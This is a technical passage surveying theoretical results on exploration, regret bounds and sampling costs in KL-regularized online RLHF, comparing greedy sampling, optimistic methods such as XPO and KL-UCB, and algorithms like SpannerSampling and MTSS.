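Wu and colleagues proved that a learner can achieve logarithmic regret without an exploration bonus or confidence set. Their algorithm samples one response from the Gibbs policy for the fitted reward and the other from π_ref.

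Learning without an exploration bonus works because, for rewards between 0 and 1, the KL penalty keeps each response's probability under every candidate policy within a factor of e^(1/β) of its probability under π_ref. A learner that underrates some responses therefore keeps sampling them, and their labels eventually correct its estimate.

In the proof, the quadratic bound from the path calculation limits each round's loss to 1/β times an average squared error under some Gibbs policy on the path. The error is measured relative to a response from π_ref, which takes care of the constant that comparisons can't reveal. Replacing the policy on the path by the one the learner actually played multiplies the bound by at most e^(2/β), since both are within a factor e^(1/β) of π_ref. The eluder dimension d_E then limits the sum over rounds. With probability at least 1 − δ, the result is

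Reg(T) ≤ (4/β)·e^(2/β + 1)·d_E·log(NT/δ).

(The main text of the paper displays the factor as e^(1/β), but the proof gives e^(2/β).)

Wang and colleagues remove the eluder dimension with an averaging argument. Any policy from an earlier round gives each response at least e^(−2/β) times its probability under the policy on the current path. All past data therefore count as data from the current policy, discounted by that factor. The squared error in round t is then at most of order e^(2/β)·log(NT)/t, and summing over rounds gives regret of order (1/β)·e^(2/β)·log T·log(NT). The corresponding bound for KL-UCB is (d_E/β)·log(NT), so greedy sampling has the better bound when e^(2/β)·log T is smaller than d_E.

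The table shows how these factors grow as β falls. The last column takes T as one million and leaves out constants.

| β | (4/β)·e^(2/β + 1) in Wu and colleagues' bound | Eluder dimension above which greedy sampling has a better bound than KL-UCB |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 15 | 38 |
| 1 | 80 | 102 |
| 0.5 | 1,190 | 750 |
| 0.25 | 130,000 | 41,000 |
| 0.1 | 53 billion | 6.7 billion |

At β = 0.1, with d_E = 10 and log(NT/δ) = 30, the bound of Wu and colleagues is about 1.6·10^13. A Gibbs policy can't lose more than 2 per round, so the theorem is uninformative until the run is nearly 10^13 rounds long. The bound is this large partly because the proof applies the worst ratio in every round. Once the estimate is accurate to within β on every response, the policies on the path differ from the learner's by a factor of at most e² ≈ 7.4, so the exponential factor should matter mostly early in the run,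 when the estimates are poor.

The bounds also don't show that greedy sampling gains anything by labelling its own responses. Wu and colleagues prove in the same paper that n comparisons of responses drawn entirely from π_ref give a policy that loses at most

(6/β)·e^(2/β + 1)·log(N/δ)/n.

A learner that deployed the Gibbs policy but requested labels only on reference responses would have total regret of the same order as Wang and colleagues' bound. Labels on the current policy's responses probably do help, but the greedy bounds are too loose to show it. Zhao and colleagues' two-stage bound does show it when π_ref covers the rewards well.

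### Simulations with three and six responses

Wu and colleagues compared greedy sampling with optimism in a problem with six fixed responses and five-dimensional prompts, using β = 1. For rewards, the optimistic method added a bonus with a coefficient of 0.3 or 0.5. The regret curves had similar shapes, with greedy sampling slightly higher, as expected from its larger constant. Greedy sampling also converged at β = 1/2 and 1/3. These values of β are all well above the 0.1 common in practice. A penalty this strong makes the learner sample every response fairly often anyway, so the test could hardly have shown an advantage for exploration.

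Wang and colleagues tested a much wider range of β, from 2 down to 0.0005. Their problem had three prompts, three responses and five candidate reward functions, and they averaged ten runs of 5,000 rounds. Greedy sampling had substantially lower regret than KL-UCB under strong and moderate penalties. As β fell, greedy sampling tended to get stuck on inferior responses, and KL-UCB eventually did better. The bounds predict this trade-off, but three responses are too few to show at which β it would appear for text.

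### The exponential factor is partly real

Wu and colleagues leave open whether the exponential factor is necessary. A small example suggests that greedy sampling can't avoid a factor like it. Suppose two responses have rewards 0 and 1, and π_ref gives the better one with probability e^(−1/(2β)). The learner is given the common response's reward of 0 but has to estimate whether the rare one's reward is 0 or 1. With no data on the rare response, both values fit equally well, so suppose the fitting procedure returns 0.

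The learner's Gibbs policy is then π_ref itself. The rare response first appears in a comparison after about ½·e^(1/(2β)) rounds, and the learner incurs a regret of about 0.5 in each of them. At β = 0.1 this is only 74 rounds and a total regret of 37, but at β = 0.05 it is 11,000 rounds and a total regret of 5,500. An optimistic learner assumes from the start that the rare response has a reward of 1, so it returns that response nearly every time and gets the labels it needs at once.

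Xie and colleagues prove a result of this kind for Online DPO, which refits the policy to all past comparisons with the DPO loss and samples both responses from it. For any β below about 0.087, they construct a problem with two responses where, with constant probability, every policy from the first ½·e^(1/(8β)) rounds loses at least 1/8. The same holds for DPO on a fixed dataset from π_ref, they add, so drawing one of the two responses from π_ref would presumably not help. The bound is weak at ordinary values of β, since ½·e^(1/(8β)) is only 6 rounds at β = 0.05, but it reaches 134,000 rounds at β = 0.01.

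Optimistic methods also have an exponential factor, e^(2R_max) in XPO's bound, because when one response is much better than the other, the label gives little information about the size of the reward gap. Xie and colleagues described this factor as intrinsic to the Bradley–Terry model and found it in every earlier guarantee. *Avoiding exp(R_max) Scaling in RLHF through Preference-based Exploration* (2025) then gave an online algorithm that needs a number of comparisons only polynomial in the reward scale. The algorithm repeatedly upgrades the policy that supplies the second response, so that the two responses stay close enough in quality for the label to be informative. Greedy sampling, as Wu and colleagues define it, always compares against π_ref, so it can't benefit from this idea.

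### Replacing the exponential factor with a coverage assumption

Lee, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Provably Efficient Regularized Online RLHF with Generalized Bilinear Preferences*, show that a greedy learner can achieve polylogarithmic regret (a power of log T) with no factor exponential in 1/β. Their setting is more general than Bradley–Terry because it allows circular preferences, where A usually beats B, B beats C and C beats A. No reward function can describe such preferences, so the learner looks for an equilibrium policy, which no other policy beats once the KL penalties on both sides are included.

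The equilibrium policy still has a Gibbs form,

π(y) ∝ π_ref(y)·exp(P(y beats π)/β),

but π now appears on both sides. Even with a short list of responses, the learner has to solve an equation to find it. Wu and colleagues, who also treat general preferences, apply the formula repeatedly, and in their experiments this converges.

Lee and colleagues model the probability that one response beats another as σ(φ(y)ᵀΘφ(y′)), where φ lists d features of a response and Θ is an unknown matrix with Θᵀ = −Θ. Their greedy learner plays the equilibrium policy for its estimate of Θ. The other response comes from an exploration policy ρ, which must cover the feature space: in every direction, the average squared feature under ρ is at least C_min. The regret is then at most of order

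(1/β)·d⁴·(log T)²/(γ·C_min),

where γ is the smallest slope of the curve σ, and also at most d²·√(T/(γ·C_min)) up to logarithmic factors. It measures lost win probability against the strongest opponent, so it isn't directly comparable with the regret in reward used elsewhere.

The exponential factor disappears because ρ is assumed to provide the exploration. In the two-response example, give each response its own feature. If ρ is π_ref, then C_min is e^(−1/(2β)), and dividing by it brings the exponential back. If ρ picks each response half the time, C_min is ½ and there is no exponential factor, but someone who can sample from such a ρ no longer has an exploration problem in this example. Lee and colleagues suggest that developers could approximate ρ by combining several language models or varying the temperature, and they show how to find an approximate ρ when the prompts are diverse enough.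 The bound is also large. C_min can't exceed 1/d, so the bound grows at least like d⁵. With d = 10, β = 0.1 and C_min = 0.1, it exceeds T until T reaches several hundred million, even without the constants.

Lee and colleagues' proof relies on the strong convexity of the penalty instead of the Gibbs formula, so it works for many penalties other than KL. It also seems to allow an inexact planner. If the learner plays a policy that is only within ε of equilibrium for its estimate of Θ, then by their argument the loss in that round increases by at most 2ε, and the rest of the bound already uses the policy that the learner played. To keep the regret polylogarithmic, ε would still have to fall about as fast as 1/t. Lee and colleagues don't state this extension, and their theorems assume oracles for the equilibrium, for sampling from any policy and for fitting Θ. The fit is a convex problem, so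 only the other two oracles are unrealistic for text.

They also analyze a learner that explores with ρ for a fixed number of rounds, fits Θ once and commits to the resulting policy. This learner needs the equilibrium only once, but its regret grows like √T.

### Bounded regret for a different target

Kang (2026), in *Demystifying the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Greedy Alignment Methods*, proves that the total "temperature-zero regret" of greedy RLHF stays bounded however long it runs. This regret is the reward lost by answering with the response that the fitted reward ranks highest instead of the truly best one. It ignores the KL penalty and the randomness of the learner's policy, so the result doesn't contradict the logarithmic bounds, which apply to a different kind of regret.

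The theorem requires every candidate reward function, including the true one, to have a unique best response to each prompt, ahead of all others by at least a fixed margin. The class of candidates must also be compact, and the learner must fit the reward exactly. Choosing the response with the highest fitted reward then either gives the best response for essentially every prompt or loses at least a fixed amount of reward on average. The probability of the second case falls exponentially with the number of comparisons, so the sum of these probabilities over all rounds is finite.

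The bound is still exponential in 1/β because the learner samples both responses from its Gibbs policy, which may rarely return the response it needs to learn about. Working through Kang's constants for pairs of responses gives a factor of e^(8B/β), where B is the largest absolute reward after subtracting the average under π_ref. With B = ½, the factor is about 55 at β = 1 and about 10^17 at β = 0.1.

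In a simulation based on Wu and colleagues' six-response problem, with β from 1/3 to 1, the best response had the highest fitted reward almost everywhere well before round 100. Kang selected a problem with a clear gap between the best two responses, and the fitted class included a reward function with ties, which the theorem doesn't allow.

These results help explain why reward models can be useful long before the policy has converged. They don't help when the objective is KL-regularized value. In the three-response example, always answering C has no temperature-zero regret but has a lower KL-regularized value than π_ref. For text, finding the top-ranked response also requires searching over all possible responses, so temperature-zero regret assumes an exact optimization at deployment that the Gibbs policy doesn't need.

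### What greedy sampling still assumes

With greedy sampling, the learner doesn't need an exploration oracle to search for an informative policy, compute a bonus or minimize a loss that an optimism term makes non-convex. It still has to fit the reward exactly and sample from the exact Gibbs policy for that reward in every round.

Leaving out the bonus makes these draws somewhat easier. With rewards and bonuses both between 0 and 1, the KL-UCB target can produce a response up to e^(2/β) times as often as π_ref does, compared with e^(1/β) times for greedy sampling. This ratio determines how many draws a rejection sampler needs in the worst case. But greedy sampling depends more on the policy having the Gibbs form, because it relies on that policy's randomness instead of deliberate exploration. A sampler that drops rare responses removes this exploration, leaving only the reference draws to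 correct the learner.

The two-response example shows a tradeoff between labels and draws. At β = 0.05, the greedy learner waits about 11,000 rounds for its first useful comparison, during which each response takes only one draw from π_ref. Once it learns that the rare response is better, its Gibbs policy produces that response 22,000 times as often as π_ref does, so a rejection sampler needs about 22,000 draws for each response it returns. The optimistic learner avoids this wait but needs those 22,000 draws per response from the first round.

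## How many samples the assumed step must cost

In the two-response example, the learner needed either many labels or many draws to find a rare good response. Foster and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, a learner that uses few labels has to make a great many draws. They count the two separately: T_data is the number of responses whose reward the learner asks for, and T_comp is the number of responses it draws from any policy. An algorithm succeeds if its final policy is within ε of optimal with probability at least 1 − δ.

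### Putting a price on each draw

The framework covers linear softmax policies,

π_θ(y|x) ∝ π_ref(y|x)·exp(⟨θ, φ(x,y)⟩/β),

where φ(x,y) is a vector of d features with length at most 1 and θ ranges over a convex set Θ. Setting θ = 0 gives π_ref. If the reward is linear in the features, the optimal policy is also of this form. The learner knows the list of possible responses and the set Θ, but it finds out about π_ref and the features only by calling an oracle:

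- The weak sampling oracle takes a prompt and returns one response from π_ref, along with its features.
- The strong sampling oracle takes a prompt and a θ, and returns one response from π_θ, along with its features.

Any language model provides the weak oracle. The strong oracle is Xiong and colleagues' policy improvement oracle for linear rewards, except that it returns a single draw and each call is counted. The strong oracle is unrealistic for text because π_θ may have no token-by-token form even when π_ref does.

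Earlier bandit research used an optimization oracle, which here would return the response with the highest ⟨θ, φ(x,y)⟩. Optimization and sampling are equivalent, up to polynomial factors, when the feature vectors form a convex set. The feature vectors of a finite list of texts don't form a convex set, and the next example shows how much optimization and sampling can differ in that case.

### One hidden response

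The lower bound comes from a problem with a single prompt and Y possible responses. The reference policy nearly always gives a null response, which has reward 0. With a small probability p, it gives the one good response y*, which has reward 1. It never gives the other responses, which also have reward 0. The feature vector of y* is a unit vector θ*, and the feature vector of every other response is zero. Foster and colleagues pick y* and θ* at random.

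Here p is the larger of e^(−1/(2β)) and 1/C*, where C* is a chosen limit on C_cov. The optimal policy then has a value of at least 1 − β·log(1/p) ≥ ½, so to come within ¼ of it, a learner must give y* at least a quarter of the time. A rarer response would be harder to find but also worth less, because the KL penalty would offset its reward. At p = e^(−1/β), the optimal value is only about β·log 2.

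The learner can look for y* by asking for the reward of an arbitrary response, which succeeds with probability 1/(Y−1), or by drawing from π_ref, which succeeds with probability p. It can also guess a θ and draw from π_θ, which multiplies the weight of y* by exp(⟨θ, θ*⟩/β). This factor is very large if θ points almost the same way as θ*, but in high dimensions a guess is nearly always almost perpendicular to a random direction. The inner product exceeds β with probability at most e^(−β²d/2), and when it doesn't, the weight of y* grows by a factor of at most e.

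Until one of these attempts succeeds, the learner sees only null responses and zero rewards, so it can't improve its guesses step by step. The proof compares the actual run with an imaginary one in which every answer is zero. The final policy of the imaginary run can't depend on y*, and it misses the target at least half the time. The two runs differ only if some attempt succeeds, and adding up the chances of success gives Theorem 2.1. For ε = δ = ¼, any algorithm that works on all problems with C_cov ≤ C* has either

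T_data ≥ Y/8, or T_comp ≥ c·min( e^(β²d/2), e^(1/(2β)), C* ),

where c is a constant. This holds even with the strong oracle. For text, Y/8 would mean labelling an eighth of perhaps 10^470 responses, so only the second alternative is realistic.

The table shows how the middle term grows for rewards between 0 and 1, and how many features the problem must have before the first term stops being the smallest.

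| β | e^(1/(2β)) | Features needed (1/β³) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 12 | 125 |
| 0.1 | 148 | 1,000 |
| 0.05 | 22,000 | 8,000 |
| 0.02 | 72 billion | 125,000 |

At β = 0.1, the bound is manageable if the reward range is small. The bound depends on the ratio of the reward range to β, so rewards between 0 and 5 at β = 0.1 belong in the last row.

With few features, the strong oracle makes y* easy to find. In two dimensions, for example, a learner can try three values of θ pointing 120° apart. One of them has an inner product of at least ½ with θ*, and a draw from its policy returns y* about half the time or more. The weak oracle doesn't allow this, so for a learner with only the weak oracle, the proof gives min(e^(1/(2β)), C*) in any dimension.

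An oracle that returned the highest-scoring response would find y* in two calls, one with θ and one with −θ. For almost any θ, one of these has a positive inner product with θ*, and y* is then the unique maximizer.

The strong-oracle bound also depends on the oracle not returning probabilities. If it returned π_θ(y) along with each response y, the learner could compute the partition function of π_θ from the probability of the null response, and from that the inner product ⟨θ, θ*⟩. The learner could then recover θ* with about d calls along the coordinate axes, and a draw from π_θ* would almost certainly be y* when β is small. Foster and colleagues remark only that lower bounds may be harder to prove with this kind of access. The weak-oracle bound would still hold, because the probabilities under π_ref contain no information about θ*.

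### Where a free oracle hides the work

Many of the regret theorems discussed earlier need a number of labels only polynomial in d and 1/β. A learner with low regret soon has a near-optimal policy, so Theorem 2.1 applies to it. In the worst case, its exact steps must replace a number of draws exponential in 1/β.

XPO, which adds an optimism term to the DPO loss, leaves the search for the hidden response to its exact minimization step. If XPO has sampled only null responses in the hidden-response problem, the DPO part of the loss is the same for every θ, so the optimism term alone determines the minimizer, which is the θ that makes the null response least likely. Since π_θ gives the null response with probability (1−p)/Z_θ, this is the θ with the largest partition function Z_θ, namely θ*. The exact minimizer therefore identifies the direction of y* before y* has been sampled, because Z_θ is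 a sum over all responses, including y*. A learner that had to estimate Z_θ from reference samples could not distinguish one θ from another until it drew y*.

KL-UCB finds y* by evaluating its bonus for every possible response, so counting one oracle call per round doesn't measure its running time.

The theorem is also a worst-case result. If π_ref already gives a good answer once in 50 tries, C_cov may be around 50, and the lower bound is then too small to be an obstacle.

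### SpannerSampling spends draws instead of labels

SpannerSampling, which came up earlier as the nearest thing to a regret theorem for an inexact sampler, uses only the weak oracle. Its number of draws grows in proportion to C_cov, as the lower bound suggests it must. It works with feature differences, v(y,y′) = φ(y) − φ(y′), because these determine reward differences. The matrix Σ starts as a small multiple of the identity and adds vvᵀ for each labelled pair. The learner's uncertainty about a pair is

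u(y,y′) = √(vᵀ Σ⁻¹ v),

which is large if v points in a direction that few labelled pairs cover.

In the first phase, the learner samples up to T_span pairs from π_ref for each prompt. As soon as a pair's u exceeds a threshold ν, the learner queries both rewards, adds the pair to Σ and moves on to the next prompt. The labelled pairs form the "spanner" in the algorithm's name.

Each added pair raises log det Σ by at least log(1 + ν²), and log det Σ can grow only by about d in total, up to logarithmic factors. The learner therefore labels at most about d/ν² pairs, however many it draws. In the hidden-response problem, the learner never labels a pair of null responses because such a pair has v = 0, so it can draw thousands of them and label only pairs that contain y*.

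The second phase has T_exp rounds, each with five steps:

1. Fit θ to all the labels by least squares.
2. Draw a comparison response y′ from π_ref.
3. Set f(y) = ⟨θ, v(y,y′)⟩ if u(y,y′) ≤ ν, and f(y) = 0 otherwise.
4. Draw y from the policy proportional to π_ref(y)·exp(f(y)/β), using the rejection sampler SoftmaxSampler.
5. Ask for the rewards of y and y′.

The final policy is one of the policies from the second phase, picked at random.

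### Why truncation keeps rejection sampling affordable

To see how many samples the truncation in step 3 can save, suppose every response has a true reward of 0, so π_ref is optimal and C_cov = 1. If the learner wrongly estimates a reward of 1 for a response that π_ref produces once in a million draws, then at β = 0.05 its Gibbs policy produces that response 99.8% of the time. This one error would make a rejection sampler need about a million draws per response.

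Truncation prevents this. With high probability, the estimation error satisfies √((θ−θ*)ᵀ Σ (θ−θ*)) ≤ E, where θ* is now the true parameter of any linear problem and E is of order R_max·√d, up to logarithmic factors. The learner sets ν = β/E. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, every response that escapes truncation has

|⟨θ − θ*, v(y,y′)⟩| ≤ E·u(y,y′) ≤ E·ν = β,

so exp(f/β) is within a factor of e of its correct value. A truncated response gets f = 0, the same as y′ itself. The unnormalized weight of any response is therefore at most e times the correct weight of either y or y′, whichever is larger.

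The normalizing constant could also cause trouble if it were too small. If the responses that escape truncation have at least half the optimal policy's probability, the constant is at least 1/(2e) times its correct value. Putting the two together gives

π̄(y)/π_ref(y) ≤ 2e²·max( π*(y)/π_ref(y), π*(y′)/π_ref(y′) ) ≤ 2e²·C_cov,

where π̄ is the truncated policy. In the example with equal rewards, the ratio is at most 15 instead of a million.

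The condition on the normalizing constant can fail for some prompts and some y′, but the first phase makes this rare. After that phase, for most prompts, pairs from π_ref are uncertain with probability at most on the order of 1/T_span. Replacing one response in the pair with one from the optimal policy raises this probability by at most a factor of C_cov. The learner makes T_span large compared with C_cov, which takes more draws but no more labels.

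KL-UCB adds a bonus to uncertain responses. SpannerSampling can instead ignore them in the second phase because it has already labelled the directions that the optimal policy is likely to use.

### The cost in labels and draws

Leaving out constants and logarithmic factors, Theorem 3.1 gives

T_data ≈ d²R_max²/(β·min(ε,β)) and T_comp ≈ C_cov·(R_max²/β²)·T_data².

With d = 10, R_max = 1 and β = ε = 0.1, the learner needs about 10,000 labels, 10^10·C_cov draws and a million prompts. Drawing each answer from the finished policy takes around C_cov reference draws. The lower bound requires only about C_cov draws in total. Both draw counts grow with C_cov, but they differ by a factor of ten billion in this example. Foster and colleagues leave open whether the polynomial factors can be reduced.

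The table compares SpannerSampling with two algorithms that draw from the trained policy.

| Algorithm | Labels | Sampling calls | What it still assumes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Online DPO | About C_cov in the worst case | As many as labels | Strong oracle |
| XPO | d²/ε² | Two per round | Strong oracle and exact minimization of a non-convex loss |
| SpannerSampling | d²R_max²/(β·min(ε,β)) | C_cov times a polynomial | A bound on C_cov |

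All three rows are for linear softmax policies with scores as feedback. Foster and colleagues expect SpannerSampling to extend fairly easily to classes with bounded eluder dimension, but it is less clear how to handle transformers.

### Exploring only with policies from the class

In proper exploration, every response the learner sends for feedback is a fresh draw from some π_θ with θ in Θ. Online DPO and XPO are proper, as is any other method that picks its next policy by minimizing a loss over Θ and then labels that policy's responses. SpannerSampling is not proper, because it chooses which draws to label and truncates the policy.

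Theorem 4.1 shows that, under a complexity assumption, no proper algorithm can both use a number of labels polynomial in d, 1/β, 1/ε and 1/δ and run in time polynomial in d, e^(1/β), 1/ε and 1/δ. The rewards here are between 0 and 1, so e^(1/β) is at least C_cov, and the result holds even if the running time may grow polynomially with C_cov. SpannerSampling stays within both limits.

The proof encodes a logic puzzle in the features. The puzzle has d yes-or-no variables and a list of clauses, each specifying values for at most k variables. The goal is to satisfy as many clauses as possible, and even approximate solutions are hard to find. Each clause becomes a response. The reference policy chooses uniformly among the clause responses with total probability e^(−1/β) and otherwise gives a null response. The signs of the d coordinates of θ represent an assignment of the variables.

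With these features, ⟨θ, φ⟩ can reach 1 only if θ satisfies the clause, and is at most 1 − 1/k otherwise. A tilt of e^(1/β) offsets the rarity of a clause response, but a smaller tilt leaves the response rare. So the probability that π_θ gives any clause response is at most about twice the fraction of clauses that θ satisfies. Unless the learner has already found a fairly good assignment, nearly all its labels go to the null response.

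To solve a puzzle with such a learner, one can run it and answer every reward query with zero. If clause responses stay rare, the zeros are almost always correct, so the learner must end with a good policy, and the signs of that policy's θ give a good assignment. If some π_θ gives clause responses more often, the signs of that θ are already a good enough assignment.

A proper learner has time to draw clause responses from π_ref and examine their features, but it can't get their rewards because each label has to go to a fresh draw. SpannerSampling, by contrast, examines a draw before deciding whether to label it. The theorem therefore doesn't cover a developer who filters responses before sending them to annotators, although filtering doesn't guarantee efficiency.

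### The complexity assumption no longer holds

Foster and colleagues prove Theorem 4.1 under the randomized Exponential Time Hypothesis, which concerns the 3-SAT problem. A 3-SAT formula is a list of clauses, each satisfied if at least one of its three conditions on yes-or-no variables holds. The problem is to decide whether some assignment of the variables satisfies every clause. Under the hypothesis, no randomized algorithm can solve 3-SAT with n clauses in time 2^o(n), where the exponent grows more slowly than n.

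This hypothesis is false. Anthropic's *A 2^{o(n)} Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) gives a deterministic algorithm that runs in time 2^o(n) for n variables, with a proof formalized in Lean 4. OpenAI had announced a refutation one day earlier, on October 26. The version that Foster and colleagues use also fails, because a formula with n clauses has at most 3n variables and a deterministic algorithm is a special case of a randomized one. Theorem 4.1 as stated therefore has a false premise and does not establish its conclusion.

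The conclusion also holds under the weaker assumption that no randomized algorithm solves 3-SAT in quasi-polynomial time. Foster and colleagues do not state this, but it follows from the sizes in their reduction. They take k of order log d and β of order 1/log³ d, so e^(1/β) is only 2^O(log³ d). Their conversion of a 3-SAT formula with n clauses into a puzzle keeps d polynomial in n and produces at most 2^O(log² n) clauses. A proper learner within both limits would therefore solve 3-SAT in randomized time 2^O(log³ n), which is quasi-polynomial.

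A randomized quasi-polynomial algorithm for 3-SAT would be a much stronger result than refuting the hypothesis. An algorithm that takes 2^(n/log n) steps, for example, would refute the hypothesis but is far from quasi-polynomial. Theorem 4.1 therefore still holds as long as no such quasi-polynomial algorithm exists, even if the hypothesis is false.

The refutation also has no effect at practical sizes. Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, calculates that OpenAI's algorithm is an exhaustive search on every input with fewer than 2^131071 variables and clauses. The refutation does not affect Theorem 2.1 at any size, because the theorem counts oracle calls and needs no complexity assumption.

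### Comparisons instead of scores

To use SpannerSampling with comparisons, the learner replaces least squares with the logistic loss of the Bradley–Terry model. According to Foster and colleagues, the guarantee then needs e^(R_max) times as many labels, which is about 2.7 times as many for rewards between 0 and 1 and 148 times as many for rewards between 0 and 5. The number of draws presumably rises too, since it grows with the square of T_data.

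Both lower bounds also hold when the learner sees comparisons instead of scores. The rewards in the two constructions contain no noise, so a learner can simulate a Bradley–Terry comparison from two scores. Any algorithm that uses m comparisons therefore gives one that uses 2m scores, and Theorem 2.1 holds with Y/16 comparisons in place of Y/8 scores.

### Coverage of tokens instead of whole responses

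A language model builds a response from H tokens, and the learner can ask for a next token after any prefix. Foster and colleagues use this in a second algorithm, MTSS (for "multi-turn spanner sampling"). Its cost depends on token-level coverage,

C_cond = max of π*(a|x, prefix)/π_ref(a|x, prefix),

where the maximum is over all prompts, prefixes and next tokens a. If the optimal policy makes each of 100 tokens in some response twice as likely, C_cond can be 2 while C_cov is 2^100 ≈ 10^30.

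MTSS keeps a set of informative prefixes for each position and works backward from the last token. It completes each stored prefix using the policies already fitted for later positions. It compares the KL-regularized reward after the stored token with the reward after a fixed "anchor" token, and fits that position's parameters by regression on the differences. The number of labels is polynomial in d, H and 1/ε, among other quantities, and the number of next-token draws is polynomial in C_cond and the number of labels. Neither number depends on vocabulary size, so an "action" can be a longer piece of text, such as a lemma in a proof. Foster and colleagues call the result a proof of concept because its polynomial factors are much worse than those of SpannerSampling.

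The possible saving is smaller than 2^100 suggests, because C_cov is at most about 22,000 for rewards between 0 and 1 at β = 0.1. C_cond can even exceed C_cov, because its maximum includes prefixes that the optimal policy almost never produces. Suppose half of all reference responses start with one token and have a reward of 1. The others start with a second token, after which one continuation in a thousand has a reward of 0.6 and the rest have a reward of 0. At β = 0.1, C_cov is about 2, but C_cond is about 288, which is the ratio for the rare continuation after the second token.

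MTSS also requires the optimal policy to be a linear softmax policy at every token, which linear rewards don't guarantee. Foster and colleagues give an example with two positions, two tokens and a uniform reference policy, in which one of the four responses has a much higher reward than the others. The two possible first tokens have identical features, so a token-level linear policy must choose each half the time. Such a policy produces the best response with probability at most ½, while the optimal policy produces it almost always.

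*On the Power of (Approximate) Reward Models for Inference-Time Scaling* (2026) suggests that some assumption of this kind is unavoidable. It considers a sampler that can draw next tokens after any prefix and query an approximate reward model on prefixes. The hard case hides a path of 2T/3 tokens in a text of T tokens. With b choices per token, an algorithm that takes Q steps finds the path with probability at most Q/b^(2T/3), even though the reward model's errors satisfy a stated bound. For b = 2 and T = 60, b^(2T/3) is about a trillion. If the reference policy chooses evenly between two tokens, C_cond is at most 2, so good token-level coverage does not make sampling efficient without further structure. MTSS relies on its linear assumption to apply what it learns at one prefix to another.

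Another lower bound applies to samplers that only have to cover a reweighted target distribution approximately. This is a natural goal when the samples will be labelled, because coverage then matters more than exact probabilities. *Learning to Reason with Curriculum II* (2026) proves that for some base distributions over sequences of length L, a sampler limited to order √L draws can cover the target only up to a factor polynomial in L. For a text of 10,000 tokens, √L is 100, far smaller than the exponential numbers of draws above. But if π_ref almost never produces the only good answer, even approximate coverage takes about as many draws as the hidden-response problem.
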